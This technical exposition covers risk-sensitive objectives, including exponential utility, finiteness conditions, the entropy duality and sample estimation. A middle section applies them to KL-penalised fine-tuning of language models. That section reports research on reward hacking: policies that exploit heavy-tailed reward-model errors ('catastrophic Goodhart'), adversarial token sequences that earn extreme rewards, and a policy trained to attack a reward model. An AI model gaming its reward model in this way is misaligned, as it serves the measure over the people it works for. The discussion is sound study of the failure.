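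Only costs that the agent can incur repeatedly affect the spectral radius. If the task begins with a one-time set-up step that costs 1,000, the effective cost rises by 1,000 and $a^*$ stays the same. Rewards inside a loop can raise $a^*$. Suppose the agent alternates between two states, incurring a cost of 3 when it leaves one and receiving a reward of 1 when it leaves the other, and each move ends the task with probability 1/2. A full loop has probability 1/4 and a net cost of 2, so $a^* = \ln 4/2 = 0.693$. Without the reward, $a^*$ would be $\ln 4/3 = 0.462$. If the reward were 3, the loop's net cost would be zero and $a^*$ would be infinite.

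When several loops pass through the same state, checking each one separately is not enough. Suppose each step of the one-state task costs either 0 or 0.4 with equal probability, so that the mean is still 0.2. The loop that costs 0.4 has probability 0.45, and on its own it would allow any $a$ up to about 2.0. But the weighted probabilities of the two loops add up, and the condition is

$$0.45 + 0.45e^{0.4a} < 1,$$

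which gives $a^*=0.502$. This is slightly below the 0.527 for a constant cost of 0.2, since the variation in the cost per step adds to the variation in the number of steps.

A random policy can have a finite value even if it sometimes takes an action that would have infinite cost if repeated forever. In the task with an exit, at $a=0.6$, an agent that leaves with probability $q$ before each step has a loop factor of $1.015(1-q)$. Its cost is finite if $q$ is more than about 1.5%, although leaving at once has a lower cost.

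### The exponential Bellman equation

To find the best policy, the agent can apply the backward recursion for exponential utility to the smallest achievable expectation $W(s)$ from each state, which satisfies

$$W(s)=\min_u\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,u)\exp(-a\,r(s,u,s'))\,W(s'),$$

with $W=1$ at the end state. The risk-averse value is $-\frac1a\ln W(s)$. This is the exponential version of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for sequential decisions. Denardo and Rothblum (1979), in *Optimal stopping, exponential utility, and linear programming*, are among those who used exponential value functions of this kind before.

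Su and colleagues prove that if the process is transient and the best achievable value is finite from every state, then some deterministic stationary policy achieves it. The values of that policy are the only solution of its equation, $W=BW+b$. The theorem also covers policies that depend on the whole history, so if every stationary policy has an infinite value, no policy that changes its behaviour over time can have a finite one. It allows rewards of mixed sign, which earlier results for total rewards did not, so a task can include both costs along the way and a prize for finishing.

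The theorem's condition of a finite value matters because the equation can have solutions when the value is infinite. In the one-state task without the exit, at $a=0.6$, the equation is

$$W = 1.0147W + 0.1127,$$

and its solution is $W=-7.6$. An expectation of an exponential cannot be negative, so this number does not correspond to any policy's value. The false solution remains even if we add the exit. The equation then has two solutions, the correct one of $e^{1.8}=6.05$ and the false one of $-7.6$.

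Three standard algorithms handle the false solution differently:

- **Policy iteration** alternates between computing a policy's values and choosing better actions given those values. Suppose it starts with the policy of always continuing. It computes $-7.6$, compares this with 6.05 for leaving, and keeps the infinitely costly policy because $-7.6$ is smaller. The algorithm needs a starting policy with a finite value, and Su and colleagues say that they have no practical method of finding one.
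- **Value iteration** applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation repeatedly. If it starts from $W=0$, as they recommend, it rises towards the correct solution from below. In this example it prefers to continue for 39 iterations and then switches to leaving.
- **Linear programming** finds the largest values that satisfy $W\leq BW+b$ for every action. If the task has no exit and $a$ is too large, the program is unbounded, which correctly signals that no finite value exists.

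In policy iteration, checking the solution of $W=BW+b$ for negative entries is enough to catch the error. In a transient process, every solution has at least one negative entry if the spectral radius $\rho$ of the policy's matrix $B$ is 1 or more. This is because $B$ has a non-negative left eigenvector $f$ with eigenvalue $\rho$, and transience guarantees that $f^\top b$ is positive. Multiplying the equation by $f^\top$ gives $(1-\rho)f^\top W=f^\top b>0$, which is impossible if $\rho\geq1$ and $W$ has no negative entries.

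### Positive, negative and mixed rewards

In *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, Liu and Koenig (2012) study when the expected utility exists and when its maximum over policies is finite, without assuming that the task ends.

One of their examples produces a tie like the earlier one between $-H$ and $-H+1$. An agent reaches its goal with probability 1/2 at every step and can choose between an action that costs 1 per step and one that costs 2. The cheaper action is better however long the task lasts. Its critical parameter is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and the other action's is half that, about 0.347. At $a=\ln 2$, always choosing either action gives an expected utility of minus infinity. Between 0.347 and 0.693, the objective correctly prefers the cheaper action, but only because the other's expected utility is minus infinity.

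The conditions depend on the signs of the rewards.

| Rewards | Risk-averse agent | Risk-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never negative | The best expected utility is always finite | It is finite if every policy has a finite expected utility from every state |
| Never positive | It is finite if at least one policy has a finite expected utility from every state | It is always finite |
| Mixed | Expected utility exists if the rewards alone have a finite mean or the costs alone have a finite exponential expectation | Expected utility exists if the rewards alone have a finite exponential expectation or the costs alone have a finite mean |

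"Every" and "at least one" differ here because the agent picks the policy with the maximum value. It can avoid an infinitely bad policy if a better one is available, but a single infinitely good policy makes the maximum infinite.

The risk-averse value can be infinite even when the expected utility is finite. If a policy is certain to earn an infinite total reward, its expected utility is 0 and its value is plus infinity. A mere chance of an infinite reward does not make the value infinite, for the same reason that a coin flip for a prize of any size has a limited value. In *Entropic Risk for Turn-Based Stochastic Games*, Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) say that one advantage of the objective is that it remains meaningful when the mean total reward is infinite. They show that with non-negative rewards, a player facing an opponent also has an optimal policy without memory or randomisation.

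With mixed rewards, the expected utility can fail to have a limit. If an agent receives $+1,-1,+1,-1$ and so on forever, its running total alternates between 1 and 0, so neither the total nor its expected utility has a limit. Liu and Koenig also give an example where the total reward has a limit but the expected utility does not. In the risk-averse version, the agent moves back and forth between two states at a cost, with a 50% chance of leaving at each step. After leaving, it collects 1 per step forever, so its total reward is infinite with probability one. But at $a=\ln2$, each extra step in the loop halves the probability of staying that long and doubles the exponential, so long stays keep the same weight. As the number of steps increases, the risk-averse value eventually alternates between about $-1.22$ and $-1.42$. The condition in the table excludes this case because the rewards alone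 have an infinite mean and the costs alone have an infinite exponential expectation.

For mixed rewards, the conditions in the table must hold for every policy and starting state. Liu and Koenig prove that the expected utility exists for stationary policies and conjecture that it exists for the rest. If the best expected utility exists, it is finite for a risk-averse agent when at least one policy's costs alone have a finite exponential expectation from every state. For a risk-seeking agent, the corresponding condition on rewards must hold for every policy.

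### Discounting and random termination

Reinforcement-learning researchers often interpret a discount factor of 0.9 as a 10% chance that the task ends after each step. For a risk-neutral agent, the two are equivalent. A reward $k$ steps ahead counts in full with probability $0.9^k$ and otherwise doesn't count, so its mean contribution is multiplied by $0.9^k$, just as it would be under discounting.

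For a risk-averse agent they can differ without limit, as Su and colleagues show with the one-state example. If the task never ends and the agent discounts at 0.9, the return is

$$-0.2\,(1+0.9+0.81+\cdots)=-2.$$

This return is deterministic, so its risk-averse value is $-2$ at every $a$. If the task instead has a 10% chance of ending after each step, the mean return is still $-2$, but the risk-averse value is $-3.66$ at $a=0.4$, $-6.06$ at $a=0.5$ and minus infinity from $a=0.527$ onwards.

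If the chance of ending is the same at every step and independent of everything else, discounting never underestimates the value with random termination for a risk-averse agent, and never overestimates it for a risk-seeking one, whatever the rewards. This is because discounting replaces the random total for a given sequence of rewards with its mean, and a risk-averse agent never prefers the random total to its mean.

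Discounting can also change which policy is best. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe an agent with $a=1$ that chooses repeatedly between two gambles. The riskier one pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the safer one pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. With a discount factor of 1/4 between choices, the agent's best policy is to take the safer gamble first and the riskier one ever after, because discounting shrinks the later stakes enough that the riskier gamble's higher mean outweighs its risk. If the agent instead has a 1/4 chance of reaching each next choice, with no discounting, the stakes stay the same. It then faces the same problem every time and always takes the safer gamble. A risk-neutral agent would always take the riskier one under either model.

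Jaquette proved in 1976 that with finitely many states, the best discounted policy eventually stops changing, as it does in this example. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that this can fail with infinitely many states.

Discounting prevents the divergence when the reward per step is bounded, because it keeps the total bounded. But if the designer introduced the discount factor only to represent random termination, discounting makes the value finite by removing the risk that the agent was supposed to take into account. Liu and Koenig add that discounting makes sense as interest on an investment, but that outcomes such as human lives often earn no interest.

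### Tasks that never end

For a process without an end state, the total cost is usually infinite, so the objective is the effective cost per step over a long run. Howard and Matheson's procedure for endless tasks uses this criterion. If the agent can get from any state to any other under a fixed policy, then Biswas and Borkar (2023), in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control*, give the long-run effective cost per step as

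$$\frac1a\ln\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the spectral radius of the weighted transition matrix. With finitely many states and bounded costs, this is finite at every $a$. The spectral radius no longer has to be below 1, because it now measures how fast the exponential of the total cost grows with each step.

With infinitely many states, the known results usually require a small $a$. Biswas and Borkar report one such condition for bounded costs. It assumes that the agent reaches a particular state within $K$ steps on average, from every state and under every stationary policy. If $K=10$ and no step costs more than 0.2, the condition guarantees a solution for $a$ below about 0.022. This limit may be far stricter than necessary, since the condition is only sufficient and applies to any process with the same $K$ and maximum cost.

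The average can also behave strangely when the process has states that the agent eventually leaves for good. Take the one-state task again, without the exit, and let the agent remain in the end state forever at no cost. The ordinary average cost per step is zero. The long-run effective cost per step is also zero for $a$ up to 0.527, but beyond that it is

$$0.2-\frac{\ln(1/0.9)}{a},$$

which is 0.024 at $a=0.6$ and 0.095 at $a=1$. From the end state it is always zero. The average criterion is therefore finite where the total is infinite, but it assigns a permanent cost per step to a task that is certain to end.

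## The relative-entropy form and KL-penalised fine-tuning

In the control problems, Whittle's fictitious opponent chose the noise and incurred a quadratic penalty for implausible values. Exponential utility can be written with a similar opponent for any distribution of outcomes. This opponent changes the probabilities, and its penalty grows with how far it moves them. Developers use the same formula when they fine-tune a language model with a penalty for moving away from a base model, so the conditions for a finite value matter there too.

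The penalty uses the KL divergence, or relative entropy. If $P$ is the original distribution and $Q$ the altered one, it is

$$KL(Q,P) = E_Q\left[\ln\frac{dQ}{dP}\right],$$

where $dQ/dP$ is the new probability of an outcome divided by the old one. The KL divergence is zero if $Q$ equals $P$ and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat. Making an event of probability $p$ certain, without changing the relative odds inside it, costs $\ln(1/p)$ nats. Rigging a fair coin to land heads every time therefore costs 0.69 nats.

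### The identity

The risk-seeking value of $X$ under $P$ is

$$\frac1a\ln E_P[\exp(aX)] = \sup_Q\left\{E_Q[X] - \frac1a KL(Q,P)\right\}.$$

To prove this, first suppose that $Z = E_P[\exp(aX)]$ is finite. Exponential tilting multiplies each probability by $\exp(aX)$ and divides by $Z$, which gives a new distribution $P_a$. For any $Q$ with a finite mean and a finite KL divergence from $P$, we can split the logarithm of the probability ratio into two parts:

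$$\ln\frac{dQ}{dP} = \ln\frac{dQ}{dP_a} + aX - \ln Z.$$

Averaging over $Q$ and rearranging gives

$$E_Q[X] - \frac1a KL(Q,P) = \frac1a\ln Z - \frac1a KL(Q,P_a).$$

The last divergence is never negative, so the left side can't exceed $\frac1a\ln Z$, and it reaches that value when $Q$ is the tilted distribution.

For the coin flip between 0 and 100 at $a=0.01$, tilting raises the chance of 100 from 50% to 73.1% and the mean from 50 to 73.11. The divergence is 0.111 nats, which gives a penalty of about 11.1 at a weight of $1/a=100$ per nat. Subtracting the penalty from the tilted mean gives 62.01, the risk-seeking value calculated earlier.

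If $Z$ is infinite, there is no tilted distribution, but we can discard the outcomes with $X>n$ and tilt the rest. The right side of the identity is then at least $\frac1a\ln E_P[\exp(aX);X\leq n]$, where the expectation counts only outcomes with $X\leq n$. This bound grows without limit as $n$ increases, so both sides are infinite. Lleo and Runggaldier use the identity under the name "free energy-entropy duality", which they take from Dai Pra and colleagues (1996). They define the left side only when the expectation is finite.

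At the critical parameter, the value can be finite even though no $Q$ attains it. If $X$ has the inverse Gaussian distribution from the earlier example, the value at $a=0.5$ is 2, but the tilted distribution has an infinite mean and an infinite divergence from $P$. If we truncate the tilted distribution at a level $n$, the objective approaches 2 as $n$ grows.

### An opponent who changes the odds

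Applying the identity to the loss $L=-X$ gives the risk-averse version:

$$-\frac1a\ln E_P[\exp(-aX)] = \inf_Q\left\{E_Q[X] + \frac1a KL(Q,P)\right\}.$$

The agent values each option as if an opponent could worsen its odds, subject to a penalty of $1/a$ per nat of relative entropy. For the same coin flip, the opponent raises the chance of 0 to 73.1%. This lowers the mean to 26.89, and adding the penalty of 11.10 gives the risk-averse value of 37.99.

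QuantEcon works through the case where $X$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. The opponent does best by lowering the mean by $as^2$ and leaving the variance unchanged. The penalty for this distortion is $as^2/2$, so the agent's value is $\mu-as^2/2$, halfway between the original and lowered means.

Instead of a price, the opponent can have a budget. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* treats the problem of finding the worst expected loss over all distributions within $r$ nats of a reference distribution. The identity bounds this worst case, because for every $a$ and every $Q$ within the budget,

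$$E_Q[L] \leq \frac1a\ln E_P[\exp(aL)] + \frac ra.$$

The worst case is therefore finite whenever the loss has a positive $a^*$. With a heavy tail, the right side is infinite at every $a$, and the worst case can be infinite too. *What's in a ball?* (2015) reports that even an arbitrarily small KL budget can allow distributions with an infinite mean, and concludes that the KL divergence is inadequate for reference models such as the lognormal.

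### A weak penalty is a large risk parameter

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a base language model $\pi_0$ and train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then train a policy $\pi$ to write responses with high predicted reward $U$. Because the reward model makes mistakes, they usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. The objective is

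$$E_\pi[U] - \beta\,KL(\pi,\pi_0).$$

This is the expression inside the supremum, with $U$ for $X$, $\pi_0$ for $P$ and $a=1/\beta$. The best achievable value is therefore

$$\beta\ln E_{\pi_0}[\exp(U/\beta)],$$

and the best policy, if there is one, gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_0\exp(U/\beta)$. A weak penalty corresponds to a large risk parameter.

The exponential appears because training optimises how often the policy gives each response. It does not imply that the developers want a risk-seeking model. The training objective is linear in expected reward, so if the score for a given response is noisy, only its average matters.

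The objective is finite for $1/\beta$ below $a^*$, where $a^*$ now describes the upper tail of the reward for responses drawn from the base model. For example, if this reward is exponentially distributed with mean 1, then $a^*=1$.

| $\beta$ | Value of the objective | Mean reward of the best policy | Its KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 1.1 | 2.64 | 11 | 7.6 |
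| 1.01 | 4.66 | 101 | 95 |
| 1 | infinite | no best policy | – |

The objective's value rises slowly as $\beta$ approaches 1, but the policy moves very far from the base model. At $\beta=1.01$, the policy's average reward is 101 times the base model's.

The divergence in the formula compares whole responses and equals the sum of the expected divergences at each token (a word or a piece of one). If a training program averages over tokens instead, the effective $\beta$ is smaller. With responses of 1,000 tokens, $\beta=1$ in such a program is equivalent to $\beta=0.001$ in the formula, or $a=1{,}000$.

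### Heavy-tailed rewards

Now suppose the base model's reward has a Pareto tail, with $P(U>t)=1/t^2$ for $t\geq1$. Its mean is 2. Rewards above 10,000 have a probability of 1 in 100 million and average 20,000. Consider a policy that produces such a reward once in every thousand responses and otherwise keeps the base model's relative odds. Its mean reward is 22, an increase of 20. Its divergence from the base model is

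$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-8}} + 0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-8}} \approx 0.0105 \text{ nats}.$$

For the same 0.0105 nats, no policy could raise the mean of a standard normal reward by more than 0.145.

Even at $\beta=1{,}000$ the penalty is 10.5, so the change still raises the objective. At $\beta=1$ million the same change lowers it, but a more extreme change raises it. Raising the chance of a reward above 100 million to 1 in 10,000 adds about 20,000 to the mean, with a KL divergence of 0.0027 nats and so a penalty of about 2,700. Such a policy exists however large $\beta$ is, and the objective has no upper limit.

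The decay rate of the tail explains why. Raising the chance of exceeding a high level $t$ to some small $p$ adds at least about $pt$ to the mean reward and at most about $p\ln(1/P(U>t))$ nats to the KL divergence. The added divergence per unit of added reward is no more than about $-\ln P(U>t)/t$, the decay rate that determines $a^*$. With an exponential-rate tail, this ratio settles at some $c>0$ as $t$ grows, and a penalty with $\beta$ above $1/c$ is enough to make extreme rewards unattractive. With a normal tail, the ratio keeps rising. With a heavy tail, it falls to zero, so no fixed $\beta$ is enough.

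Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, any target $M$ and any $\delta>0$, some distribution has a mean above $M$ and a divergence below $\delta$ from the original. Their proof raises the chance of exceeding $t$ to $k/t$ for a constant $k$, which adds at least about $k$ to the mean while the divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows. They define a heavy tail as one whose decay rate tends to zero. This is the same as $a^*=0$ except for tails like Nakagawa's, whose decay rate has no limit.

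The result carries over to language models because a model generates its response one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues reweight the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on its reward, then compute the probability of each next token from the reweighted distribution. These next-token probabilities define an ordinary policy with the required reward and divergence.

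The title of their paper refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Suppose $U=V+\varepsilon$, where $V$ is the true utility of a response and $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. If $V$ is light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small change in the mean of $V$, by the same bound as for the opponent with a budget. In the Pareto example, if $V$ is standard normal under the base model, the policy that gains 20 in reward can gain at most 0.145 in utility. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for the limiting case, in which the reward goes to infinity and the utility ends up no better than the base model's. This part of the argument doesn't require $V$ and $\varepsilon$ to be independent.

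The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. When the objective is infinite, other sequences of policies also push it to infinity, including some that improve the true utility. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together. They are more worried about training with a fixed KL budget, where a policy can raise its reward by making its hacks more extreme, making them more frequent, or improving its honest responses. They argue that once the reward is large, the policy gains more by giving up quality and using the budget for more extreme hacks.

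They also consider applying a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, to the policy's average reward. This makes the problem worse when the reward has a heavy tail. Rare extreme responses can bring the bounded function close to its maximum with almost no divergence from the base model, so every near-optimal policy under the KL penalty stays close to the base model and has about the same utility as it.

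### When light-tailed error is enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the utility $V$ and the error $\varepsilon$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the expected utility of the best policy goes to infinity as $\beta$ goes to zero.

The theorem as printed needs a stronger condition. The paper defines heavy tails formally but not light ones. If "light" includes exponential-rate tails, the best policy doesn't exist at small $\beta$, so there is no limit to take. Suppose $V$ is exponential with mean 1 and $\varepsilon$ is exponential with mean 2. The objective is finite only for $\beta>2$. At $\beta=2.01$ the best policy has an average error of 402 and an average utility of 1.99. As $\beta$ falls to 2, the average error grows without bound while the average utility stays below 2.

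The theorem is correct if $E_{\pi_0}[\exp(U/\beta)]$ is finite at every $\beta$, in other words if $a^*$ is infinite. By independence, tilting by $\exp(U/\beta)$ is the same as tilting $V$ and $\varepsilon$ separately. The expected utility is then

$$\frac{E[V\exp(V/\beta)]}{E[\exp(V/\beta)]},$$

which tends to the highest possible utility as $\beta$ goes to zero. (The printed proof is circular, since one step assumes that the expected utility goes to infinity.) Their companion theorem about keeping only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold does state a condition of this strength: the error's tail must fall faster than every exponential.

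The same three cases appear in best-of-$N$ selection, where the base model writes $N$ responses and the user receives the one with the highest reward. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) assumes a bounded true reward and an independent error. As $N$ grows, the true reward of the selected response tends to its maximum if the error is normal and to the base model's average if the error is heavy-tailed. If the error is Laplace, it tends to the mean of the true reward after tilting by the error's decay rate. The limit of 2 in the example above comes from the same formula.

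Independence is much harder to defend than a light tail. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice, and they give an example in which unbiased error isn't enough. Let $V$ be standard normal, and let the error be normal with mean zero and variance 4 when $V$ is between $-1$ and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high rewards then come almost entirely from responses of ordinary quality with a large error. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting utility of high-reward responses as 0. It is actually 1, because with normal error the responses that reach very high rewards are concentrated near $V = 1$, the top of the noisy range. Their point still stands because the utility stays bounded.

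Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find a similar failure on problems with right and wrong answers. If both groups' rewards are normal, and wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger variance, selection helps at small $N$ and then drives accuracy towards zero. The KL-penalised optimum does the same. Suppose half of the base model's answers are correct. Their rewards have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while the rewards of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. Tilting both groups gives log-odds of a correct answer of

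$$\frac1\beta - \frac{0.345}{\beta^2}.$$

Accuracy rises from 50% to 67% at $\beta=0.69$, falls back to 50% at $\beta=0.345$ and is practically zero at $\beta=0.1$. Every reward in this example has a normal tail, so the objective is finite at all three values of $\beta$.

Dependence between error and true utility could also explain a result that would otherwise conflict with the theorem. Kwa and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues (2023) saw true performance fall as they optimised harder against small reward models, although the reward models in Kwa and colleagues' own tests appeared to be light-tailed. They suggest that responses with a high error may tend to have features that lower their true utility. They add that the earlier reward models may instead have had heavier tails.

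### What tests of reward models show

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one from OpenAssistant based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They first used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The OpenAssistant model's rewards looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous because they included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. They then used Llama 7B-chat to generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, and Starling's rewards for these also looked roughly normal. The second test is more relevant because the theory concerns responses from the base model, and the base models used in practice don't write random tokens.

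A test that samples 16,000 responses gives little information about rewards with a probability much below 1 in 16,000. If the reward is normally distributed, these rewards begin about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best policy's average reward reaches that level at a KL divergence of about 7 nats. At larger divergences, the policy depends mostly on rewards that the test never sampled.

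To look further out, Kwa and colleagues used an optimisation method that searches for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best sequence had a reward of 2.2377, and its log-probability under Llama was about $-1{,}340$. They considered a policy that gives this response 1% of the time and otherwise follows the base model. Its divergence is

$$0.01\,(\ln 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 \text{ nats}.$$

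The paper prints a minus sign before 1339.70, which would make the divergence negative, but the stated total is right. The printed formula for the reward gain is $0.01\times(2.2377-0.3329)$, which equals 0.0190, but the stated result is 0.02571. The stated result follows if the base model's average reward is $-0.3329$ instead of $0.3329$.

The conclusion is the same with either figure. With the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats, a policy could instead return only the best 1 in about 630,000 of the base model's responses, which Kwa and colleagues say would gain far more reward. Adding the adversarial response would increase the KL-penalised objective only if $\beta$ were below about 0.0014 with the smaller gain or 0.0019 with the larger one. However, Kwa and colleagues searched only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences and do not rule out a more extreme one.

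Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, likewise say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They therefore created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards with a KL penalty and judged it with a separate, stronger reward model. As the policy moved away from the base model, the training reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. Replacing the KL penalty with one based on a different divergence gave more stable results.

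The experiment shows that KL-penalised training can fail in this way, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tail. Raising rewards to the sixth power turns 2 and 3 into 64 and 729. Since $\beta$ stayed at 1, the penalty was also far weaker relative to the differences in reward between ordinary responses.

In a second experiment, the policy learned to attack a reward model by sending it token sequences directly, many of which can be nonsense as text. Under the KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's scores eventually fell. But $a^*$ depends on the tail under the base model, not the trained policy, so the experiment is better evidence that optimisation can find extreme rewards than that the original objective was infinite.

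Gui and colleagues ran the widest check, with correctness labels for every response. They used public data with 32 responses per prompt, covering 65 combinations of task and reward model. Best-of-$N$ rarely failed in the upper tail, and all the failures were in code generation. They also drew 256 answers per problem for two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy showed no statistically clear decline with any reward model that was given both question and answer. With one that was given only the answers, accuracy on one of the sets peaked at $N=4$ and had fallen by six percentage points at $N=256$.

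These tests can't show what happens at larger $N$. In simulations with Student's $t$ error, Gui and colleagues saw performance clearly decline by $N=512$ with up to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, performance was still rising at $N=512$, although under their theorem it must eventually return to the base model's average.

Best-of-$N$ is also a less severe test of a reward than a KL-penalised optimum, because it uses only the order of the rewards and so can't give a response extra weight for being extreme. For the Pareto reward, the best of 64 responses has a mean reward of 14.2 and a divergence of about 3.2 nats, whereas the reweighted policy reached a mean reward of 22 with a divergence of 0.0105 nats.

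### If text is finite

A model with a limited context can write only finitely many responses, and a given reward model assigns each a finite reward. The reward is therefore bounded, $a^*$ is infinite, and a best policy exists at every positive $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues concede this in a footnote. They call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

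A bounded reward keeps the objective finite, but the bound may not help much in practice. Suppose the Pareto reward is capped at a million, so that the base model reaches the maximum with probability $10^{-12}$. At $\beta=1{,}000$ the objective is about 972,000, although the base model's mean reward is 2, and the best policy gives a maximum-reward response almost every time. Keeping the policy close to the base model would take a $\beta$ above roughly 36,000. As with bounded losses, these results depend almost entirely on where the limit is.

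The objection is stronger when the extreme responses are very improbable. If a response has probability $q$ and reward $m$, the value is at least $m-\beta\ln(1/q)$. When $q$ is $\exp(-1340)$, as for the adversarial sequence, the reward must exceed that of ordinary responses by about $1{,}340\beta$ before the response noticeably affects the value. Whether the tail is dangerous depends on how large the reward model's errors are relative to the log-probability of the text that triggers them.

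KL-penalised fine-tuning can produce a bad policy even without extreme rewards or a large set of responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, whose base-model probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The rare third output has the highest reward because of a spurious feature. If its reward exceeds the first output's by $d$, it becomes more likely than the first once $\beta$ falls below about $d/3.2$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, the average acceptability falls to 0.4, compared with 0.743 for the base model.

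For bounded rewards, it matters most whether the reward model ranks the best responses correctly. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for the case where true quality and reward are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the base model. The table applies it to an accurate reward model and to one that reverses the order of the best half of responses.

| $\beta$ | KL divergence | True quality, accurate reward | True quality, top half reversed |
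|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The KL divergence is the same for both reward models, so monitoring it would not reveal the mistake. Reversing the bottom half instead would barely matter, because the true quality at $\beta=0.1$ would still be 0.90.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to improve the top of the ranking by scoring responses against written criteria, which they refined by comparing pairs of very good responses. Refining the criteria raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4% on health questions and from 37.2% to 49.6% on finance questions.

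## Estimating the value and its gradient from samples

The examples so far used known distributions. A learning agent usually has only a sample of outcomes, so it replaces the expectation with an average. From $M$ observed losses $L_1,\dots,L_M$, the estimated effective cost is

$$\hat C = \frac1a\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M \exp(aL_i)\right).$$

This estimate is finite for any data because the sum has finitely many finite terms, so a program's output never shows that the true value is infinite. Very large exponentials can exceed the range of numbers that a computer can store, which could serve as an accidental warning, but standard code prevents this by subtracting the largest loss before exponentiating and adding it back afterwards.

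### When the largest loss takes over

The sum is at least $\exp(aL_{\max})$, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest loss in the sample, and at most $M$ times as much. The estimate therefore lies between $L_{\max}-\ln(M)/a$ and $L_{\max}$. For large $a$ the largest term dwarfs the others, and the estimate is close to the lower end:

$$\hat C \approx L_{\max} - \frac{\ln M}{a}.$$

Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2018), in *Convergence of large deviation estimators*, call this the linearization effect, because $a\hat C$ becomes a straight line in $a$ with slope $L_{\max}$. If losses have no upper limit, this slope depends on one observation and would differ in a new sample.

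The largest of $M$ losses is typically near the level that one loss in $M$ exceeds. For a Pareto loss with $P(L>x)=1/x^2$, this level is $\sqrt M$. With $a=1$ and 10,000 samples, the estimate is then about $100-9.2=90.8$. With a million samples it is about 986. The table applies the same calculation to two other losses. (Actual estimates tend to be slightly higher, since the other large losses also contribute.)

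| Samples | Pareto, $a=1$ | Exponential with mean 1, $a=2$ | Standard normal, $a=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 90.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 986 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 100 million | 9,982 | 9.2 | 3.8 |
| True effective cost | infinite | infinite | 5 |

*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) notes that when an expectation is infinite, the sample average goes to infinity with probability one as the sample grows. The estimate therefore tends to the correct value, but at any sample size it is finite and depends mostly on how much data the agent has. For the exponential loss, using 100 times as much data raises the estimate by only 2.3.

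### How many samples a finite value needs

The normal loss in the last column has a finite effective cost, but 100 million samples still give an estimate well below it. Most of $E[\exp(aL)]$ comes from losses near $a$, because tilting a standard normal distribution by $\exp(aL)$ moves its mean from 0 to $a$. The sample has to reach that far. The normal tail falls roughly like $\exp(-x^2/2)$, so the largest of $M$ losses is near $\sqrt{2\ln M}$. Setting this equal to $a$ gives

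$$M\approx\exp(a^2/2).$$

At $a=10$ this is $\exp(50)$, or about $5\times10^{21}$ samples.

Rohwer and colleagues use this argument to find the largest usable $a$ for a sample of size $M$. For normal data, they conclude that it grows like $\sqrt{\ln M}$, leaving out a constant factor. The full threshold, $\sqrt{2\ln M}$, follows from a limit theorem in *Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model* (2018). It is about 3.7 for a thousand samples, 5.3 for a million and 6.4 for a billion. For a normal loss with standard deviation $\sigma$, these are limits on $a\sigma$.

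With an exponential-rate tail, the threshold stays at $a^*$ as the sample grows, because no amount of data can make an infinite expectation usable. The value can be much easier to estimate when losses are bounded. In a test by Rohwer and colleagues, 20 samples were enough for an accurate estimate at every $a$ they tried when the variable equaled 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. This was enough because 20 samples almost certainly include the worst outcome. If that outcome had a probability of one in a billion, they would almost certainly miss it.

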